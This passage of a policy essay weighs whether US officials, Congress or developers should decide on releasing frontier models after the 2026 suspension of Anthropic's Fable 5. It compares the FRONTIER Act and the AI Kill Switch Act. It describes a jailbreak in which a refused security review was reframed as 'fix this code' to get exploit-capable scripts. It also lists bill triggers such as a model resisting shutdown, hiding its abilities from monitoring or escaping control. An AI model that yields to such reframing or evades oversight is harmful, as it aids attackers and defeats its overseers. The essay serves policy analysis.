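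The draft also leaves open the question that divided Anthropic and the Commerce Department. Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe jailbreaks and use the scale to decide how to respond to the others. The draft does not propose a severity level at which a product should come off the market, or an independent grader whose findings would bind both the company and the government. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it reported that its own assessment had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak.

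## The case for letting security officials decide

The officials behind the June suspension acted on the view that a developer's confidence in its own safeguards cannot settle a question of national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have argued this in speeches, interviews and posts rather than in one document. They do not claim a general power to license models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on Executive Order 14409, states that the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or pre-clearance.

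Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, took a stronger position before a House committee in July. He said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stay outside the order's voluntary process, according to S&P Global (2026). In practice, officials ask for cooperation and decide for themselves when they don't get it. Five arguments support giving them that power.

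### The public bears the harm

A misjudged release can do great damage, and most of it falls on people who had no part in the decision, such as a bank's customers or a hospital's patients. The developer collects the revenue but pays for only a small part of the damage, so it will tend to accept more risk than the public would. Someone who acts for the public should therefore be able to stop a release.

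Risks to the payment system helped draw Bessent to the issue. Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*, reports that banks had warned that advanced models could endanger the Federal Reserve systems they use to send each other money. One of these, Fedwire, carried more than $283 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly $4.6 trillion per working day, and the private alternatives could not handle all of its traffic. By comparison, investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion. These figures do not measure the damage from an outage, since payments would be delayed rather than lost, but they suggest that no developer could compensate the public for a long one.

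In April, Bessent and the Federal Reserve's chair met the heads of the largest banks to discuss Mythos. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett then said Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out", as Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* reported.

Withholding a model can hurt the public too. Cairncross himself said in September that AI had exposed security problems that organisations had neglected for decades. Defenders need capable models to find those problems, and an official who blocks a useful model suffers none of the harm when a hospital finds a flaw too late.

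Cairncross answers in CyberScoop's *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says* that governments are "buying time for our systems to become more secure". Delay helps if defenders get the model before attackers do. The executive order's plan to give trusted partners early access follows this logic, but the June directive did not, because defenders who used Mythos 5 lost access to it for two weeks.

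The administration has also applied the argument unevenly. In August it left open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, out of its voluntary testing programme. On the same day, Cairncross was promoting American open models abroad, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so a misjudged release would be harder to correct than Fable 5's.

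### Officials know things they cannot disclose

A model's danger depends partly on who is trying to misuse it and which systems they could reach. Intelligence agencies know things about both that a developer does not, and they often cannot share them without exposing a source or telling attackers where to look. A developer's assessment is therefore incomplete even when its tests are excellent, and people who have seen the secret evidence should make the final judgement.

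An AI developer has no good way to investigate a customer's links to a foreign state. Herrera and Nolan recount that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos in the weeks before Fable 5's launch. Anthropic later added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to the company said Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. But outsiders cannot tell whether the suspicion was correct, and the firm named in some news accounts said there was no basis for it.

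People bound by a secret judgement cannot check it or correct its mistakes. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that the executive order bases access to models "on criteria that no one outside can see", whereas the European Union's AI Office evaluates models under published legal powers. Lutnick's June letter raises the same problem because, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the two models made possible. Without that explanation, Anthropic could hardly fix or rebut the threat.

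Some checks are possible even when testing standards are secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal for the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors of the classified standards. Staff with security clearances could look for errors without publishing the threshold. This would be an improvement, though it would not help a company that received an unexplained order.

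The argument also depends on the government pooling its knowledge before it acts. Kessler told the committee that the June directive went through no interagency review and did not need one. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration has cut the staff of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

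Secret knowledge was relevant to only part of the June dispute. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* relayed a claim that the bypass had opened the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic could test that claim at least as well as the government. There is good reason to defer to officials about what hostile groups are planning, but much less reason to defer to them about how a model responds to prompts.

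### Developers profit from a low rating

A developer that rates its model as low-risk can sell it sooner and to more people. People tend to judge leniently when they profit from the result, so the final decision should belong to someone who earns nothing from the sale.

When the June dispute began, Anthropic had just raised $65 billion and filed to list its shares. David Sacks, the White House adviser, accused it of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", in a post quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic's first statement about Amazon's finding left out the exploit code, which gives the charge some support. But the company had kept Mythos Preview off general sale in the spring, so the prospect of revenue does not decide every release.

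Officials earn nothing from the sale of a model, but they have grudges and favourites. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes an administration official who said of Anthropic, "They screwed us," and a source familiar with the administration's thinking who suggested the solution might be an "attitude fix". A week after the directive, President Trump said the company had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). By September, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Lutnick said he trusted Anthropic because "They've done what we asked". None of these remarks is about what Fable 5 could do. Critics suspected retaliation for Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied this.

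Money can also influence officials. The Brennan Center notes that some AI developers donated large sums to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. RUSI reports that Trump has favoured the government taking stakes in AI companies. A government that owned part of a developer would share the developer's interest in a low rating.

Defenders of the officials can reply that a company's attitude affects security, because the public depends on the developer to repair weak safeguards quickly and a company that brushes off warnings is more dangerous. The senior official who spoke to Fox Business blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. This reason would be stronger if officials had set a standard for responsiveness, such as a maximum time between a report and a temporary fix. The facts are also in dispute, since a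 source close to Anthropic said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Developers have a conflict of interest, which is a good reason not to let them be the only judges. But an independent laboratory would also earn nothing from selling the model, and it might have fewer political interests than a cabinet secretary.

### Models change faster than statutes

Legislators take years to write rules, while a new model can change the risks within months and an attacker can exploit a jailbreak within hours. A rule written for today's models may miss the risks posed by the next ones. Officials therefore need discretion to act on what they learn, without waiting for a law that describes the exact problem.

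In *After Mythos*, a policy memo that argues for government action, Rosen and Covino write that estimated model performance doubles every four months. At that rate, performance would double six times over the two years that a bill might take to pass. Cairncross said in August that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours" after it had gone through its process. He called instead for a "flexible, adaptable structure" in which companies and the government exchange information and respond quickly. In Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework* (2026), he also said the administration wanted to avoid repeating with AI what happened with the internet, whose designers put commerce and communication first and left others to add security afterwards.

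Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* applies this reasoning to the June suspension. On one of its two readings, officials who thought a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous capabilities were right to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. Nobody can take back dangerous knowledge that an attacker gains while officials wait. Officials can restore access if the danger proves small, although customers and defenders will have lost some time.

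This reasoning depends on officials later determining whether their decision was justified. On the first evening, they may have to act on a warning they have not verified. Two weeks later, testers have had time to reproduce the jailbreak, and officials can no longer cite urgency as a reason to withhold their evidence. The need to act quickly therefore justifies only a short emergency power.

Cairncross's complaint about obsolete rules is a good objection to a statute that lists forbidden test scores, but Congress could leave the technical thresholds to officials and still set how long an order lasts, what evidence officials must produce and who hears an appeal. Those rules would not go out of date with the next model. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single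 companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

A defender of wider discretion could answer that the emergency never ends, because developers keep releasing stronger models. Officials might then need their power several times a year, but they could still show evidence of a new danger each time they used it.

### Elected governments answer for national security

Decisions about national security affect everyone in a country, so in a democracy they should belong to people whom voters can remove. Voters cannot remove the chief executive of an AI company. If a model's release is a matter of national security, the elected government should therefore have the last word.

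Outside defenders of the government made this argument most forcefully in March 2026, during the dispute over military use of Anthropic's models. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* recounts how the technology analyst Ben Thompson stressed that voters had elected the US government but not Anthropic's leaders. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, warned of a "corporatocracy" in which executives control US foreign policy (Fortune, 2026). Both were discussing whether a company may refuse the government certain uses of its product, not whether it may sell the product to everyone else. Their principle also applies to releases, though, and an elected official did make the decision in June, when Trump personally authorised the export restriction, according to Quartz (2026).

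The podcast host Robert Wiblin replies that people may judge a decision as well as the process that produced it. Someone can believe in elected government and still think an official made a bad decision. This is right, but it doesn't settle who should have the power when people disagree about the outcome.

A more damaging problem is that voters can't hold anyone accountable without information. Just Security noted soon after the directive that the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The public learned of it from Axios and Anthropic's statement, and the text became available when Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Congress is also elected, while Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross are appointed, and the Brennan Center points out that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to license models. An argument based on elections therefore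 favours Congress at least as much as these officials.

Legislators held Kessler to some account by making him answer questions in public within five weeks. No comparable body can summon a developer's managers whenever it dislikes a release and then vote them out. But Kessler neither confirmed nor denied Amazon's warning, and he said only that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". The legislators had not seen that evaluation, so they could do little with it.

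### A pause or full control

A power to pause would let officials stop a release for a limited time while someone tested the evidence, whereas full control would let them decide whether each model came out, when, to whom and with what safeguards, for as long as they chose. Lutnick's language in June moved from a pause towards full control. His letter cited a legal provision for "interim controls", but when he lifted the controls he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported.

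The argument from speed supports only a pause, because the urgency passes. Classified knowledge usually supports a pause too, since officials can lift an order once the threat has gone or defenders have fixed the weakness. They could justify a much longer restriction if they knew of an exposed system that would take years to repair. Public harm would justify indefinite control over a model that gave attackers an ability no one could defend against, but officials' readiness to let Fable 5 return suggests that they did not think it was such a model. A developer has a conflict of interest for as long as it sells models, which supports permanent outside review, though not necessarily by security officials.

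Democratic accountability is the only argument that supports full control regardless of what the model is like. If elected leaders should decide because voters chose them, they should decide about every frontier model, not only in emergencies. Thompson's comparison with nuclear weapons, quoted by Gruber (2026), also points toward full control. He argues that the United States would have every incentive to destroy a private company that built such weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military. This is largely a prediction about how powerful states behave, and it applies only if AI models are comparably powerful. Officials did not treat Fable 5 as that powerful, since they let it back on general sale.

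Full control could also undermine the officials' own goal of staying ahead of China. Bessent said his task was to balance innovation and safety so that the United States could "maintain our lead." In April he had put that lead at only three to six months and praised Mythos for helping to preserve it, according to The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026). If officials held back every model for several months, American businesses could lose much of the benefit of that lead. Trump rejected a draft of the executive order with a 90-day review because he feared it would stifle innovation, and the final order allows at most 30 days. A pause of a few weeks, during which defenders have access to the model, fits Bessent's two aims better than a standing power over every release.

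## The case for a government veto set by statute

Many critics of the June suspension agree with the officials that a developer should not make the final decision on releasing a model that could cause a disaster. They object to the government taking that decision from Anthropic through a private letter that did not describe the technical evidence. They want Congress to pass a law letting officials block a release only if they apply published standards, give written reasons, set an end date and face court review. Anthropic holds a version of this view, as do analysts at two left-of-centre Washington think tanks and in the national security press.

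### A review before release or a power to intervene afterwards

On 10 June, two days before the directive, Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory testing of frontier models by a qualified third party. According to Hendrix, he wanted the tests to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Anthropic published a policy framework alongside the essay. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, compares the framework's testing regime to the Federal Aviation Administration's, because the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed the tests. So when Anthropic protested against the directive, it had already accepted that a government might need this power, and its complaint was about the evidence and the procedure.

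In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) also calls for a compulsory review before release. A developer could not release a model that failed. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models first, and any decision to block a model would be time-limited and as reversible as possible. The reviewers would consult intelligence agencies, which answers the officials' point that developers lack secret evidence. Sexton would accept as reviewer either CAISI or government-licensed private auditors, known as independent verification organisations. CAISI could use classified information more easily, but the White House could also interfere with it more easily. Private auditors would be further from politics, but the companies they audit would pay them.

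The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), focuses on how officials could misuse the power to block a model's release. It accepts that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it warns, using hypothetical examples, that officials acting in secret could give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. To prevent such abuses, it wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions that officials must disclose and courts can review. It also suggests letting Congress override any restriction, regardless of the law used to impose it.

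Rasser (2026) gives the most detailed timetable in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, an article for War on the Rocks. He proposes a new agency, built around CAISI's technical staff, that would review each frontier model for 30 days before release. If someone later reported a credible and acute threat, the agency could hold a 72-hour emergency review and order a temporary remedy matched to the danger. A narrow jailbreak might need only a patch and monitoring, while a model that gave moderate help to attackers might need narrower access and more logging. The agency would temporarily restrict a model whose safeguards did not protect a high-risk capability, and would keep emergency orders for acute threats to national security. The government would carry the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline.

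A compulsory review could delay useful models. Rasser expects most of the 30-day review to overlap with red teaming that developers already do, and he argues that customers can plan around a scheduled delay but not a sudden shutdown. His argument is persuasive only if the agency finishes on time. He puts CAISI's staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million. Sexton wants it to receive at least $100 million a year.

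OpenAI's own blueprint, published on 2 June, would also require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would decide whether to release the model, publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Khan objects that this rule would protect the public least when CAISI was busiest, and that holding a company liable after a catastrophe does not undo it. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead of automatically allowing the release.

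Some improvements may not need a new law. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), notes that under Executive Order 14409 the director of the NSA both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation proposes using outside assessors to separate those jobs, although government agencies would still make the final decision. It also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. These changes would make the voluntary scheme easier to check, but they would not give anyone a veto.

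### The two bills in the House

Two bipartisan bills introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would create emergency powers over AI models. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan sponsored the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting a new Under Secretary for AI Security | The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of CISA and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
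| Trigger | An "imminent catastrophic risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | A "covered incident" outside testing: a system interferes with a shutdown, hides its abilities or actions from monitoring, escapes control, or does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage |
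| Possible orders | Suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use, for everyone or for some users | Any proportionate action, up to a full shutdown |
| Duration | 45 days at most for a provisional order; 90 days for a final order, renewable on a new finding | No end date |
| Appeal to the department | The developer may request a hearing within 10 days and must get a decision within 30 days of the request | The developer may petition within 48 hours; the department has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal |
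| Appeal to a court | The federal district court in Washington, usually only after a final order, then the D.C. Circuit | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order |
| Maximum civil penalty for defying an order | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

The FRONTIER Act covers catastrophes that a model could cause in three ways: by helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, when that help is not publicly available; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The Act excludes information that people can already get in a similar form, but only from "a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with eight other AI models would not satisfy this exclusion. Anthropic could still claim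 that help from several products on sale is "publicly available", but the exclusion makes it harder for developers to excuse a dangerous output by pointing to their competitors.

The AI Kill Switch Act has a narrower trigger than its sponsors' announcement suggests. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office describes a power over AI systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill requires the secretary to determine that an incident has already occurred. A finding like Amazon's would probably not qualify, because researchers made it while testing the model and nobody had shown that the model had harmed anyone. The power is better suited to a system that acts against its operators than to one that obeys a malicious user.

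Obernolte and Trahan's bill would also bar any official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through the new procedure. A developer could sue over a violation. This would probably prevent another export control letter based on that risk. But a future secretary might cite foreign military intelligence users, as Lutnick did in June, without mentioning a catastrophe, and argue that the bill's limit did not apply.

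Sexton complains that the FRONTIER Act doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether to block a model. The developer would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks by the time it released the model. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed auditor, who would report at least every six months and refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours. A developer could still start selling a model between audit reports without an outsider's judgment on it.

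### A bypass reported three days after launch

Suppose a developer releases a model on day 0 and another company reports a way past its safeguards on day 3. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not apply, so the table compares the FRONTIER Act with Rasser's agency. Suppose also that the Secretary of Commerce decides there is no time to warn the developer and orders the whole model off sale, that the developer requests a hearing the next day, and that Rasser's agency considers the report serious enough for an emergency review.

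| Day | FRONTIER Act | Rasser's agency |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | No compulsory government review | The agency reviews the model for 30 days |
| 3 | The secretary makes a preliminary determination, explains in writing why there is no time for notice, and serves a provisional order; the model comes off sale | The agency starts its 72-hour review; the model stays on sale |
| 4 | The developer requests a hearing | Testers try the bypass and compare the results with their earlier tests |
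| 6 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy of the order | The agency decides whether the claim holds up and, if so, orders a temporary remedy |
| 7 to 33 | The secretary shows the developer all the information behind the order and must justify it at the hearing | Independent evaluators check the agency's finding |
| 34 | Deadline for the hearing decision | The agency finishes its written determination |
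| 36 | The provisional order may continue | Deadline for the written determination; without one, the order lapses |
| 41 | The provisional order lapses unless the secretary has issued a final order, which the developer can challenge in court | Any continuing restriction rests on the written determination, which a court can review |
| 131 | Latest end of a final order, unless the secretary renews it | Rasser sets no date |

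If the secretary had time to give notice, the developer could fix the problem or pause the model and perhaps avoid an order. The FRONTIER Act does not specify how much time the developer must have, so officials might argue that the 90 minutes Anthropic says it got in June were enough.

Anthropic announced its fix 18 days after the June directive, which would be day 21 on the bill's timeline. Under the bill, the company could then have applied to have the order lifted, and the secretary would have had 14 days to answer. The secretary would have had to lift the order if the company had met its stated conditions. Anthropic had no such list of conditions in June.

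But the whole June suspension would have fitted within the 45-day limit on a provisional order. During that time, courts could have heard only constitutional claims against the order. The secretary would not have had to publish it, since the statute requires publication only of final orders and decisions to lift an order. Anthropic would have received reasons and a hearing, and Congress would have received a copy, but the public might have learned as little as it did in June.

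Rasser's timetable leaves attackers up to three days to use a bypass while testers check it. He defends the short review on the grounds that an agency that already knows the model would be checking one specific claim. That is plausible for finding out whether the reported bypass works, but less so for finding out what else the technique could unlock, the question left open in June. Officials who thought a hostile state was already using the bypass would prefer the FRONTIER Act's immediate order. Congress could limit the harm from a mistaken order by making immediate orders expire after a few days unless testers had confirmed the danger.

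### If Congress doesn't act

Neither bill is law. The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced as H.R. 9917. The legislative tracker LegiScan (*FRONTIER Act*) lists Obernolte and Trahan's bill, H.R. 9925, as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined AI bill could be eligible for a floor vote in December. He called the process "frustratingly slow". Eleven related bills had cleared the House Science Committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor.

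This is a serious problem for anyone who needs an answer about the next model, but it doesn't show that officials or developers would decide better without a law. Meanwhile, officials could voluntarily give written reasons and end dates, though they could also stop whenever this became inconvenient.

Congress could also write the statute badly, by granting the veto before there are published standards to base it on. The FRONTIER Act gives the new under secretary 180 days to write rules for safety frameworks and auditors, and the largest developers would have at least a year after the first auditor is licensed to hire one. The secretary's emergency power does not depend on those rules. The secretary must apply published technical methods, if any exist, before making a final finding, but can issue a provisional order without any technical assessment.

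Khan warned that under OpenAI's plan, Congress might displace working state laws before the federal system could function. The FRONTIER Act carries a similar risk. Trahan's office says in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) that the bill's limit on state requirements is aimed at safety laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois.

### Regulating developers instead of rating models

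Congress may choose the wrong test for which models a law covers. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that such thresholds are poor guides to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics, though it was almost certainly trained with less computing power than the threshold. Models like it also improve when given more time to answer, and a training threshold does not count that extra computation.

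Even the total computation used in training is hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computation used to produce artificial training data, or the part of a failed training run that engineers have to repeat. They also ask what happens when a covered model designs a more efficient model that falls below the threshold. Regulators could answer these questions, but companies would have an incentive to structure their training around the answers.

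Adjusting the threshold later may not be enough. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model below it would fall outside the emergency power until Congress changed the law. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes another proposal with the same 10^26 threshold, which would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition that would take effect only if Congress approved it.

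Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate a company once its spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems. Regulators would look at each company's procedures as a whole, including how it protects secret algorithms and watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems. Tests of a finished model could miss weaknesses in these procedures. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, and their products also change quickly.

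The FRONTIER Act partly follows this model. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire someone to check that it complies. A developer above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed auditor. According to Policy Gradients, a policy publication, the auditor would judge whether the largest developers' safety practices are adequate, while the smaller companies would only have to show that they comply with their chosen framework. Representative Obernolte's office presents the spending test as a way to spare smaller companies.

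Even under company-wide supervision, someone would have had to decide whether Fable 5 should stay on sale after Amazon's report. But a supervisor who already knew Anthropic's safeguards and its record of fixing faults could have decided with better information. This kind of supervision is less effective for a small company that spends little and modifies someone else's powerful open-weight model. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want to abolish rules for individual models, and a veto would need some of those rules to cover such companies.

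### Capture by the largest companies

Large AI companies could gain influence over a permanent agency and persuade it to write standards that suit their own products or that only they can afford to meet. This is known as regulatory capture. Rasser replies that the June suspension already looked like capture, because the government acted on a competitor's private report. His claim that an agency would carry strictly less risk goes too far. A captured agency could distort every decision for years, rather than the single decision that one phone call can distort, and companies would have more reason to try to influence it.

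His proposed protections are more convincing than the comparison. The agency's leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms, Congress, not the companies, would fund it, and several accredited evaluators would compete. Staff would face conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods between government and industry jobs. The agency would have to publish unclassified findings, and it would close unless Congress renewed it.

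Technical standards would be harder to protect from the companies' influence. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods with the companies it evaluates and use measurements they supply. Whoever designs a test helps decide which models count as dangerous, regardless of the law's wording. The government needs the companies' expertise, so Khan suggests publishing the methods, having independent experts check them, and leaving the final wording to the public agency. Khan also thinks that because there are only about five leading developers to assess, government testers might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent than a new industry of private auditors.

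The FRONTIER Act requires auditors to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to disclose their funding, but it offers less protection against political influence. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the under secretary and could issue an emergency order without that official's agreement. The bill establishes the under secretary's post in a line of its definitions section, a weakness described in a LessWrong analysis, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*. The Secretary, who signed the June directive, would also hold the new power, though he would have to defend its use at a hearing and, if he kept a model off sale for long enough, in court.

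## The case for leaving the decision with developers

Others would give officials no standing veto. On this view, government scientists may test a model and warn its developer, but the developer decides whether to release it and answers in court for any harm. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and now co-chairs his council of science advisers, often makes this case. At a G20 meeting in September he said an "FDA for AI" would be a disaster for the United States, according to IANS's *US rejects ‘FDA for AI’ at G20*. He expects models would wait in a long queue, because medicines can take years to win approval and AI companies release new models every two months. He also doubts that the young founders of Google and Meta could have got a product through an approval process in Washington.

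These objections are strongest against a slow review of every product. A start-up in a garage would fall far below the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, and Rasser's proposed review would take 30 days. Sacks himself called the cut in the executive order's voluntary review from 90 days to 30 a "game changer", because companies could comply without delaying their models (MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026)). If 30 days is tolerable, the case against a compulsory review has to rest on how officials might use the power to refuse a release.

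### How much government they would accept

Most people on this side accept some government role. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, a commentary for the free-market James Madison Institute, Loesel (2026) opposes compulsory sign-off but wants CAISI to keep testing models before release with the companies' consent. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a middle position in which developers could choose to have their safety practices certified by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

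Sacks told the G20 that governments could consider disclosure rules and audits. But in May he and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had lobbied Trump not to sign an order creating a government testing regime, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Their lobbying comes closest to rejecting any government role, and Meta develops models that the regime might have covered.

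Sacks opposes a permanent approval process but defended the June directive, an emergency order against one company, so his support for developer control has limits. Four days before the directive, he had described Mythos as "at the level of a cyber weapon", according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

### What developers know about their own models

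A developer has trained the model, built its safeguards and watched people use it, while an official may have only a report and a few hours. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Katie Moussouris, the security executive who reviewed Amazon's report, describes what the researchers did. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code with flaws they had planted, for security issues. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test the repairs.

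A script that tests a fix can often also demonstrate the flaw on an unpatched system. This may explain why Anthropic reported code for exploiting a vulnerability where Moussouris saw ordinary defensive work. The developer has plenty of the technical knowledge needed to judge how much such a script would help an attacker.

The episode also reflects poorly on the developer. Anthropic had set Fable 5 to refuse a security review, but the model did much of the same work when the researchers asked for a repair instead. Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix this behaviour. She was probably too pessimistic, since Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the technique over 99% of the time, but she was right that a fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

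Another reason to doubt outside approval, Ball writes, is that developers change their models' weights almost weekly. Officials who approve a model in March may find a different one on sale in May. But he also writes that researchers do not fully understand how these systems work, and he wants outsiders to check a developer's practices as a whole. A developer's knowledge is a good reason for officials to consult it before they act, but it doesn't show that the developer will weigh the public's risk fairly.

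### Taking a model away from defenders

The open letter against the directive went to Commerce Secretary Lutnick and National Cyber Director Cairncross on 14 June, and its organisers posted it at freefable.org. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led the effort, and Moussouris signed. SC Media counted more than 100 signatories, while other reports put the number at about 80. The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They said the bypass only enabled secure code review, which several other models, including GPT-5.5, could also do. They wanted programmers and security teams to have AI so they could repair new code and decades of old code before adversaries found the flaws.

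These claims are in some tension. If Fable 5 is not uniquely good, defenders can switch to GPT-5.5 as easily as attackers can, and withdrawing Fable 5 does them little harm. The signatories could answer that a ban with little effect on either side still needs a justification. They could also point out that a hospital has to rebuild its tools and renegotiate its contracts to switch, while an attacker only has to open another account.

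The loss may also outlast the ban, because Fable 5 returned with a stricter classifier. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris says the classifier slows defenders down and most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. She thinks every American developer now has a reason to make its safeguards oversensitive, so that officials do not single it out next.

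Moussouris has seen export controls hurt defenders before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added "intrusion software" to its list in language so broad that it covered incident response and vulnerability reporting. She served on the American expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions. She also cites the 1990s, when the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, so browsers shipped with weak encryption that attackers could break. The Wassenaar case is the closer parallel to a model that writes exploits, which can do direct harm, because those controls covered tools that both attackers and defenders use, while encryption mostly protects its user.

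### How far behind are open-weight models?

Restricting an American model does less good if attackers can download a comparable foreign one. Moussouris predicted in June that many foreign and open-weight models would match Fable and Mythos within months. Tests since then suggest that foreign and open-weight models have caught up on easier tasks but not on the hardest.

In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it matched a model nearly seven months older. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the Chinese developers were catching up. It warned that it could not predict from these results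 whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had recently made.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the Chinese model trailed the leading American models on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack. The benchmark uses 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 averaged 32.2%, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models, and produced a full exploit for none of the flaws, compared with 20 for the American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did nothing to stop the testers.

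Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, which its developer released as an open-weight model in August, was still six to seven months behind the frontier on a combined cyber index from the research group Epoch AI. That puts it roughly at the frontier of early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

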